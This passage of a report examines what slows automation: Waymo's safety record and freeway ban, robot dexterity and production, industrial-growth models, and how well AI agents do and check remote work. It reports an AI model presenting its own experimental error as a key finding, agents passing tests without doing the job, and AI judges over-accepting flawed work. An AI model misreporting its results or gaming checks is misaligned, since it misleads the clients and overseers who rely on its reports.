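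It is too early to say the same about deaths. In the data Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo had no fatal crashes in its 50 million miles, but an average driver would have had only about one over that distance. By the 3/n rule, Waymo's true rate could have been more than twice the human rate. Waymo also says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths.

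Checking these claims takes a lot of work. The companies write the crash reports themselves, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" but that the federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues think reading every report by hand is unsustainable. Jang used an AI model instead, but its readings tended to match the company's version of events. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model recognized this in only 7.

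### The freeway ban

None of these crash rates cover freeways, where Waymo had some of its most serious problems in 2026. In May, its cars drove into closed construction zones. One passenger said the car "blasted through cones" and described feeling "utterly helpless" (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). Waymo stopped its freeway rides, and in June it recalled almost its entire fleet after at least 13 such incidents (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*). The recall was a software update, and the cars were ready to return to Bay Area freeways about ten weeks after the pause began.

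The update didn't solve the problem. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety." Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well.

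Waymo also issued two recalls on the same day in November, according to Carscoops, and had a fix for only one. The other covers 4,488 cars and follows 11 incidents in which cars entered closed freeway lanes (Hale 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). At the end of November, the driverless cars were still off the freeways and the DMV had set no date for their return.

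Waymo says that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that the cars hit nothing. A company can therefore have an excellent crash record despite a dangerous fault that hasn't yet injured anyone. The fix was also hard to check. It seemed good enough in July, and only more driving on real freeways showed that it wasn't.

The ban has a technical cause, although it looks like a trust bottleneck. The regulator lost confidence because the cars kept making the same mistake, and software that reliably recognized closed lanes would remove the objection. The bottleneck is also narrow, since Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas and still operates on city streets in all of them.

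### Who answers for the driving

California licenses the company instead of a driver. According to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a service. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for ordinary cars. Even at the higher of the two human benchmarks, human drivers would average only about 0.2 injury crashes over that distance. The tests can screen out very bad systems, but they are too short to show that a car is safer than a human driver.

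Supervision after launch therefore matters more. Under rules California approved in April 2026, police can cite driverless cars for traffic violations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). Local officials can order the cars out of an emergency zone, and a company that ignores the order may lose its permit, according to Sierra Daily News. The state can also restrict part of a permit, as it did with freeways, or take away the whole permit. Cruise lost both its driverless permits, according to the California State Assembly.

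Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. That is fair as a point about total deaths, but a higher standard isn't unreasonable because, as with Utah's prescription software, one fault can affect everyone at once.

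Compensation seems to be a smaller problem for Waymo than for medical AI, because car insurance already exists and crashes usually cause damage that people notice at once. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which property damage claims were 88 percent lower, and injury claims 92 percent lower, than for the overall driving population. If claims stay that low, a large company can easily afford to pay them.

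### Whether riders trust the cars

Surveys suggest that the general public's trust in self-driving cars has hardly grown. The motoring organization AAA found in late 2017 that 63 percent of American drivers would be afraid to ride in one. The figure rose to 73 percent after the Uber crash in 2018 and was 61 percent in early 2025. By then Waymo was giving around 200,000 rides a week, but only in a few cities, so most of the people surveyed had probably never ridden in a Waymo.

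Riders have been willing to pay extra for Waymo. In the spring of 2025, the price-comparison company Obi found that a Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43 on average, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. That is 31 percent more than Uber, though Waymo riders didn't have to tip. Some may have been paying for the novelty. These riders had also chosen to get in, so the prices don't show how much experience changes the mind of someone who is afraid. But Waymo would have had difficulty growing 25-fold in two years in so few cities if most people had tried it once and never come back.

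Fear held back elevators more than it does driverless taxis because everyone in a building had to use the same elevators, so the owner had to satisfy the most nervous tenants. A taxi company can start with the people who aren't afraid. If 61 percent of people refuse to ride, the other 39 percent are still far more people than 4,500 cars can serve. Tens of thousands of people had already signed up when Waymo opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

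### How little of the driving Waymo does

Waymo's cars drive over 4 million miles a week, or about 208 million a year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for roughly one mile in 15,000. If the average ride costs $20, its annual revenue is around $520 million, less than 0.002 percent of American GDP. If a full-time driver completes two rides an hour, the fleet does the work of about 6,250 drivers.

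To reach 10 percent of the miles driven in the United States, Waymo would have to grow about 1,500-fold. That would take a little over four years if the service doubled every five months, as it did until April 2025, and about 17 years if it doubled every 19 months. At roughly 1,000 miles per car per week, Waymo would need about 6 million cars. Americans buy around 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, so the industry could build that many within a few years, but the cars would also need sensors, depots and staff.

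Even then, measured growth would rise less than one might expect from the mileage. Most drivers aren't paid to drive, and GDP doesn't count the time they would save unless they used it to work. The effect would be more visible in freight, where companies pay the drivers and a truck has to stop when its driver rests. A driverless truck could run nearly around the clock. California didn't approve rules for testing heavy driverless trucks until April 2026, and it requires 500,000 miles at each testing phase.

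## General-purpose robots and how fast they could multiply

Most physical work other than driving, from packing boxes to wiring a building, is largely handling objects, and robots are much worse at that than at driving. How long this embodiment bottleneck lasts depends on when robots become skilled enough and how quickly factories can then produce them. Robots can't be copied like software, because each one needs motors, gears and someone or something to assemble it.

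### Why handling objects is hard

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers like an adult, and very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec thought evolution explained it. Abstract reasoning is recent, but animals have been seeing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless even though they are very complicated.

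Language models widened the gap, partly because they could learn from the trillions of words people had already put online. Almost nobody had recorded what their hands were doing, so robot developers have to make such records themselves. Typically, someone guides a robot by remote control through the same task hundreds of times, and the developers train a model on the resulting data, as the roboticist Benjie Holson explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

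The robotics company Physical Intelligence measured how much the data matter. It trained one model on about 400 hours of recordings from the robots it was testing, plus material from the web and from other robots. This model succeeded at 83 percent of tasks similar to those in its training. A version trained without the recordings that other robots had made in many homes succeeded at 57 percent, and in less familiar situations it followed 33 percent of instructions, down from 94 percent.

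Robots also have difficulty with tasks that depend on touch. A robot separating two pieces of fabric will distort them if it pulls too hard and lose its grip if it pulls too gently, according to People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). A person judges the force by feel, but many robots have only cameras to guide them.

Handling things also leaves little room for error. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain 2026), an evaluation for Epoch AI, notes that a robot can be 10 centimeters off when it crosses a room but not when it picks up a glass. Small error rates add up over a long task. A robot that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete ten steps in a row only about 60 percent of the time.

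### What robots can do unaided

Rivière and Denain assessed 14 robot tasks in February 2026. All three navigation tasks, such as delivering food, were in real-world use, at least as pilots. Only one of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects, picking varied items in a warehouse, had reached that stage. The table gives their figures for several kinds of handling, plus a newer result in the last row. Most of the figures come from the companies that make the robots.

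| Task | Success rate | Speed compared with a person | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Over 99% | Similar | Workplace designed around the robot |
| Folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | 60% | Uniform items |
| Sorting packages for an hour | 95% | 25% | No new package types |
| Threading shoelaces | 83% | 20% | No new shoes |
| Folding jeans | 75% | 10% or less | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts |
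| Holson's "Robot Olympics" tasks, such as using a key | 52% on average | 20% for the key | Usually under nine hours of training data per task |
| Chores in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% | Not given | Robot had to finish the whole task |

Robots do best where the owner controls the surroundings. Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without retraining. The most interesting result is therefore the one in the last row, which the company Figure published in September, for tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. The success rate was 56 percent, which is far too low for a product. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that a model trained without Figure's data on human behavior succeeded only 9 percent of the time on the same test.

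This result doesn't show rapid progress from the 12 percent success rate implied by *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026), because the tests were different. That article reports a finding from Stanford's AI Index. Comparable numbers are scarce. As *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains, tests on real robots are expensive, and someone has to put everything back after each attempt.

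Robots are further ahead in factories. Xiaomi's humanoid reached 98 percent reliability on some tasks in a car factory after four months of refinement, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). But at 98 percent, a robot that handles one part a minute fails about ten times in an eight-hour shift, so someone has to stay nearby. At 99.9 percent, it would fail about once every two shifts.

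Speed is a smaller problem. A robot that works at a third of human speed for 20 hours a day does almost seven hours of human work. Price may not be a big obstacle either. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. At a quarter of human speed, it would still take less than six months, not counting repairs.

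Yet few companies buy humanoids to do ordinary work. The research firm Counterpoint counted about 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. According to Yang (2026), more than 60 percent were for entertainment, research, education or collecting data, while 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics. Industry therefore received only about 4,000. The logistics company GXO has one of the larger plans, for up to 1,000 humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). If robots could already do a warehouse worker's job reliably at these prices, GXO would presumably want far more.

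### How well the case against dexterity holds up

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made the best-known case against dexterous humanoids arriving soon. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and most robot training doesn't record anything like what they sense. Brooks argues that developers can't teach dexterity by collecting more video if video lacks the essential information. The long wait for driverless taxis also supports scepticism, since driving leaves more room for error than handling objects does.

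The 2026 evidence has weakened the argument about touch. In 2025 Holson set a series of household challenges meant to be beyond existing robots. Physical Intelligence completed most of them within months, using cameras and simple grippers with no force sensing, so touch clearly isn't necessary to complete those tasks. Holson had expected a robot to need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter, and told Scientific American he had "wildly underestimated" what robots without one could do.

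Touch sensing may still be necessary for doing these tasks reliably. A robot that fails half the time is not reliable enough, and Rivière and Denain found no evidence that the robot that used a key could open other locks. Figure's newest robot has touch sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms, according to the company's *Introducing Helix 02*. Figure evidently thinks they help, and nothing prevents other companies from adding them.

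Binder expects general AI to solve the control problem. An AI that could do every remote job would already have mastered spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control, and people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. The AI developer Anthropic has tested a modest version of this idea by letting language models supervise software that controls a robot arm. The arm did slightly worse with the best model supervising than with no supervisor. But under earlier models it had lost most of its performance, and the strongest models now help with tasks that the software couldn't do alone. The trend supports Binder, although current results are unimpressive.

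The sceptics' best remaining argument is that robots may not work reliably in unfamiliar places. A factory owner can arrange the floor to suit the robots, but a builder can't do the same with every construction site. Robots will therefore probably become common in factories and warehouses well before they can do most repairs, construction or housework, though the evidence doesn't support an exact date.

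### How fast factories could build them

Suppose robots learn to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and demand for them becomes almost unlimited. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots factories run by ordinary people could produce three years later.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Plausible yearly output by the end of 2030 |
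|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | No estimate |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 150–600 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–500 million |

Denain and Rivière distrust the six-month doubling time for humanoids because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers don't use the robots productively. So far, growth has nearly kept that pace. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. But the counts are rough. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments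 Surge in China* (2026) cites one estimate of 19,100 for the whole world and another of over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone.

Denain and Rivière used wartime production to estimate the effect of a surge in demand. American fighter production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War surge and 2.8-fold during it, so the yearly growth factor rose by a multiple of about 2.2. For Soviet tanks, the multiplier was about 1.4. Output of four-legged robots now grows 2.3-fold a year, and applying the same multipliers gives growth of 3.2- to 5-fold a year. The range depends on which cases count as comparable. The multiplier was more than 4 for American synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, but only 1.2 for small drones during the war in Ukraine.

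Building new factories causes the first delay. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, but comparable projects outside China usually take two years or more. Converting an American car plant can take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 workers, which is a large but ordinary industrial project.

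The scarcest component is the reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Each humanoid in the estimate needs six reducers of the planetary type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year. Even if robot makers bought all of them, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could expand output 10- to 30-fold under strong demand, since making reducers doesn't require the extreme precision of chipmaking. But they assume fairly simple hands. If useful robots need more dexterous hands, like those of Tesla's Optimus, with about 50 motorized joints each, the number of reducers per robot could triple, making it harder to produce robots in large numbers.

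These numbers are large for an industry but small relative to the world economy. A humanoid that worked 20 hours a day at human speed would replace about 3.7 full-time workers, so 10 million of them would do the work of 37 million people, around 1 percent of the world's workforce. If the stock of humanoids reached 10 million at the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, it could do the work of two billion manual workers by late 2036. The embodiment bottleneck would then have lasted almost nine years after robots acquired the skill, though its effects would have shrunk throughout.

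### AI directing human hands

People would still do most manual work during those years, and AI could make them better at it. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from the institute Forethought, describes this as the first of three stages in a rapid expansion of physical production. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch what they do, advise them in real time and coordinate whole factories and building projects. This stage needs no robots and takes Coey's idea of the electrician with an AI assistant much further.

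Davidson and Hadshar think it could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains:

- **Better workers, about 2 times.** The very best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one, and AI might bring everyone up to that level or beyond.
- **Better-run firms, about 3 times.** Firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average.
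- **More workers, about 2 times.** People whose office jobs AI has taken over would move to manual work.

The gains probably overlap. Good firms attract good workers, so the difference between firms partly double-counts the difference between workers. The best firms may also have newer machines or more valuable products, which advice through an earpiece can't provide (Davidson and Hadshar allow for equipment by using two standard deviations instead of three). And twice as many workers won't produce twice as much if they share the same machines. With capital's share of income at one third, a standard production formula gives 1.6 times as much. Multiplying that by the low ends of the other ranges, 1.5 and 1.7, gives a gain of about fourfold.

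Even a fourfold gain would be enormous, and a summary of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that the tenfold gain could come "within a few years." But all the evidence comes from differences between people and firms, not from AI directing workers. A good bricklayer is good partly because of practiced hands. Workers may also resent a system that films them all day and tells them how to move, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that people could lose some of their freedom in exchange for the gains.

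### Robots that build robots

Human productivity has limits, so in the second stage robots take over the physical work, including making robots and robot factories. Production can then grow without more people. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things much faster than large ones can. Davidson and Hadshar use fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, as evidence that complex things can copy themselves quickly. But fruit flies are very different from a machine that can rebuild an economy, so the second stage matters more for growth in the next few decades.

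The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that self-copying robots could double in about a year with today's hardware, provided that AI did all the thinking. Their estimate is based on how long robots and their factories would take to produce their own value in new robots and factories. For example, if they are worth $100 billion and can make another $100 billion of robots and factories in a year, they double in a year. The six-year figure instead reflects how many robots companies wanted. Companies bought robot arms only for jobs that a pre-programmed arm could do, and most of those arms made cars or electronics rather than more arms.

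The one-year estimate assumes that humanoids must build everything, even their factories, without human help. But people would help, and existing factories could switch to making robots, so the robots would multiply faster. Davidson and Hadshar also point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. Their appendix nevertheless gives a more cautious final estimate than their main text, an initial doubling time of "a few years."

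Growth could then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar guess that the number of robots would have to double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. Suppose the number initially doubled once a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. The number of robots would grow about 500-fold in a little over five years, compared with nine years at a constant pace. The experience of other industries supports some acceleration, but a single slow component could prevent it.

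### Calculating the doubling time from industry data

Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure with more detailed data in the AI Frontiers article and in a LessWrong series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder's method is to estimate how fast an economy's machines could reproduce themselves if labor were not a constraint.

Suppose an economy has two industries, steel and machine-building, and each machine can make either 10 tons of steel a year or 2 new machines, which take 5 tons of steel each. With 100 machines, the economy grows fastest if 50 make 500 tons of steel and the other 50 use it to build 100 new machines. If 10 old machines wear out that year, 190 remain. The economy grows by 90 percent a year and doubles in about 13 months.

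Suppose each machine needs an operator and there are only 100 operators. The 90 extra machines would stand idle, so nobody would build them. If robots can be the operators and each costs a fifth as much as a machine, the economy can make 83 machines a year, each with a robot operator, instead of 100 machines without robots, and growth falls only to 73 percent.

Binder does this for 398 American industries, using government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. In symbols, the calculation finds the largest growth rate g for which

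x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where x lists the output of every industry, A gives the materials used up per unit of output, D the replacement of worn-out equipment, and B the equipment each industry needs. The table shows the resulting doubling times as Binder adds one complication after another.

| Added to the model | Equipment used as it is today | Plants running around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
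| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Time to build and install equipment | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The headline doubling time of about a year therefore assumes that people consume almost none of the output. With ordinary consumption, it is two to three years, which is still extremely fast. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets firms adapt their methods to robots and finds doubling times of four to eight months, before accounting for consumption. These figures measure physical output, and Binder doesn't convert them into GDP.

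They also describe an economy that has already reorganized itself around making machines. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools, so Binder expects the first doubling to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that output would double in about five years if investors put 13 percent of GDP into the automated sector each year, and in about twelve if they put in 0.1 percent. Investing 130 times less money delays the doubling by only about seven years because seven yearly doublings make up nearly all of that difference.

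Binder and Forethought both conclude that industrial equipment can produce its own value in about a year. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both assume full automation and current technology, and Davidson commented on Binder's drafts. The arithmetic is probably sound, so the assumptions behind it matter more.

### What the one-year figure depends on

The biggest assumption is that labor is free, which means AI and robots must do every job, from mining to repairing the machines, at a reasonable cost. Binder writes in AI Frontiers that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, but the LessWrong tables show the doubling time rising from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's use of equipment.

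Binder makes a good case that production could still grow a lot if some tasks resist automation. If one task in 20 still needs people, workers freed from the other tasks can move to it, as they do in a similar case from Jones and Tonetti. Production can then grow 20-fold before labor runs short. If production doubles every year, that takes only a little over four years. Growth would slow unless engineers had automated the hardest tasks by then.

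This is most likely to happen in construction, which is about 5 percent of the American economy today but would be about 20 percent of Binder's fastest-growing one. Building sites are also where robots' trouble with unfamiliar surroundings matters most. How fast factories can multiply depends on electricians and pipefitters, though not, as Binder says, on babysitters or lawyers. AI-directed human labor could help by letting former office workers do some of this work sooner.

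Materials look less likely to stop growth. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing the rest of the economy much. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. The table already includes the cost of switching to other energy. It is less certain whether computer chips would limit growth. In the LessWrong discussion of Part 1, a reader argued that advanced chip production might be too complex to double every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but had not studied the question in detail.

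The last assumption is that governments will allow the building. Slow construction alone would do little harm. If structures took four years to build, Binder's economy would still double in under a year and a half, before accounting for consumption and costlier mining. A refusal to let anyone build mines, power plants and robot factories on this scale would do much more harm. Binder argues that bans won't last, because a state or country that allowed the robots would soon become much richer and militarily stronger than one that didn't. That makes a permanent worldwide ban unlikely, but it leaves open how long the first countries would take to agree, and Binder's economy could otherwise double several times during a delay of a few years. A forum comment posted with Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder rightly notes that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very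 little indication of how likely it is.

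## AI agents doing remote work

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Agents don't have to be manufactured as robots do, and remote work doesn't require a body, so remote work is the best place to see how much a lack of trust alone slows automation. If agents can do the work and companies still don't use them, the likely reasons are that checking the work costs too much or that nobody will pay for the mistakes.

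### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on work that people have already done for money. The researchers bought past work from freelancers, mostly on Upwork, and kept 240 projects, such as redesigning a ring, animating an advertisement and drawing a floor plan. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less. An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

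In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects (6 of 240). By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent (38 projects), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent (99 projects) for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The next best models in Anthropic's comparison scored about 21 percent.

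Better testing explains some of the rise. For the July results, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized its drafts. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* suggests that the first tests understated what the models could do. But the three models tested in July had similar setups and scored 6.3, 8.3 and 15.8 percent, so the choice of model also matters a lot.

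The index also leaves out much of the work where trust would matter most. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve dealing with people, take time to show results (such as improving a site's search ranking), or can't easily be evaluated in a web browser. The remaining 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The judges could also compare the AI's work with a professional's finished version, which an ordinary client doesn't have.

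Most failures are partial. Udari Sehwag, who helped build the index, says in HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) that agents can do parts of a project but can't reliably finish the whole. For example, an agent might design a beautiful window with the wrong dimensions, which no client would pay for.

### Work inside an office

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, which require more background knowledge than a freelance project with a complete brief. Staff graded the results against a list of the standards they apply to each other, and would hand a task over only to a model that met every item. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met 65 percent of the items in October 2026. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2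 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models fully met the standard on any task, though Fable 5.2 came closest, at about 82 percent.

A score of 82 percent can mean that less than 82 percent of the work is done, because the remaining items may be the hardest. In the October test, one model ran a small experiment and set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Someone who read only the conclusion would have been misled, because finding the mistake required checking the experiment's setup.

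Yet people can hand a task over to AI quickly once the AI does it well enough. Epoch AI dropped basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable one on the first try, and the staff now partly automate making them.

Many workers already use AI for parts of their jobs. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,106 employed adults. Twenty percent said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was analyzing data, at 7 percent of respondents. Workers saved time on 53 percent of the tasks where AI did most of the work, and on 37 percent of those where it only helped. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

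The workers used 66 percent of AI outputs with minor edits or none. That rate looks much better than Epoch AI's own results, partly because most of these outputs covered only part of a task. But the survey couldn't show whether the outputs were correct, and workers who don't check outputs closely will also make few edits.

### Doing the work and checking it

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a growth model around the difference between doing a task and checking it. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls fast as computing gets cheaper and AI learns from more data, but the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because people have limited time and sometimes have to wait years to see how a decision turned out. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. Catalini and colleagues argue that useful output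 can grow only as fast as people can verify it.

Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did.

The two costs divide work into four zones, shown here with an example added for each.

| Zone | Automating it | Checking it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Cheap | Affordable | Making a simple chart |
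| Runaway Risk | Cheap | Unaffordable | Rewriting all of a bank's payment software |
| Human Artisan | Hard | Affordable | Transcribing a piece of music |
| Pure Tacit | Hard | Unaffordable | Negotiating a delicate business deal |

Anyone can check a simple chart against its data. A musician can check a transcription by playing it alongside the recording, although current agents have trouble transcribing music. After a negotiation, nobody can tell whether someone else would have got a better deal. Bank software is the dangerous case, because an agent could write it in days and it could seem to work for a year before a rare error lost customers' money.

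Firms still have a reason to use agents in the Runaway Risk zone, because they keep the savings while customers or the public bear part of the damage. Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of people who can check agents' work, because experts learn their judgment by doing junior work, which AI is taking over. They cite a study in which employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to others. Even if AI caused the whole drop, it would take years for the drop to reduce the number of senior experts, and Catalini and colleagues think practice with AI could train new ones faster.

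### When checking becomes the limit

Catalini and colleagues claim that even if AI does 99 percent of the work, the 1 percent of human oversight that remains will prevent explosive growth. Oversight may eventually limit growth, but the limit is high, as in Binder's case where one task in 20 still needs people. If checking takes 1 percent of the time the work used to take, a workforce of checkers could oversee 100 times as much work as people do today.

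The Remote Labor Index allows a rough test of whether checking agents' work is already the bottleneck. Suppose an expert needs two hours to check a project, always judges correctly, and passes every failed project to a freelancer, who starts from scratch. If p is the agent's success rate, the average project takes 2 + (1 − p) × 28.9 hours of human work, compared with 28.9 hours without AI.

| Success rate | Hours checking | Hours redoing failures | Output per human hour, compared with no AI |
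|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (October 2025) | 2 | 28.2 | 0.96 times |
| 15.8% (July 2026) | 2 | 24.3 | 1.1 times |
| 41.3% (November 2026) | 2 | 17.0 | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 2 | 2.9 | 5.9 times |
| 99% | 2 | 0.3 | 12.6 times |

(Using the average length for failed projects is reasonable, because Center for AI Safety found that success rates don't fall as projects get longer.)

In 2025, checking the agents' work took more time than the agents saved. At today's best success rate, people would spend 17 of their 19 hours redoing what the agent got wrong, so the agent's ability is the main limit. Checking takes more time than redoing only when the success rate passes 93 percent. Catalini and colleagues are therefore early, at least for this type of work, but they could be right within a few years if agents keep improving at the recent pace. Even a perfect agent couldn't raise output per human hour above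 about 14 times its level without agents, unless people checked less or found a faster way to check.

The obvious response is to check less, as Utah plans to do with AI prescriptions. If agents succeed 99 percent of the time, checking one project in ten would cut human work per project from 2.3 hours to about 14 minutes. But 9 in every 1,000 clients would receive bad work.

The two-hour figure is a guess. A client who has to learn the software or measure every wall in a floor plan might need six hours, which would lower the maximum gain to about fivefold. But people often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again, so agents can be useful well before they reach 90 percent.

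### Faster ways to check

Mathematics is the best counterexample to the claim that human time limits checking. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a formal language, and a short program can then confirm that each step follows from the previous ones. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A team led by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had begun the same job in 2024 and expected it to take years.

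Nobody needs to trust the AI or read such a proof, because the checking program works the same way whoever wrote the proof and doesn't have the AI's weaknesses. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement can be short, as with Fermat's theorem, which takes one line.

Most remote work has no such statement. A client can't define an attractive engagement ring precisely enough for a program to prove that a design meets the definition. Some software is closer to mathematics, and programmers can prove that parts of it do what they specified. More often, they rely on tests. A test covers only the cases somebody thought of, and an agent may find a way to pass it without doing the job.

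Using AI to check AI would work for far more kinds of work, but the evidence so far is discouraging. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index that opens and inspects the files as a client would. The center tuned the judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, then tested it on two newer ones. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the judge accepted 17.9 percent of projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent. Even if the judge accepted every project that people accepted, people rejected about two thirds of the projects it accepted.

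The judge struggled with the same things as the agents, especially operating professional software. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. This was visible only in the 3D file. Hong found a related weakness in Epoch AI's test, where models preferred their own output to better human work.

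Checking an agent's work helps much less when the checker has the same weaknesses as the agent. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 10 percent of projects and a checker misses 10 percent of those mistakes. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the agent's weaknesses, 1 percent of projects go out with an undetected mistake, and a second, equally independent checker lowers that to 0.1 percent. If the checker misses 60 percent because it has the same weaknesses, 6 percent of projects go out with an undetected mistake, and more checkers of the same type may hardly help.

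AI checkers are still useful. The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, and the critic agents in the July tests improved the work. An AI critic can therefore save human time by making bad work rarer, even if a client shouldn't accept a project based on its review alone.

### How often agents cheat

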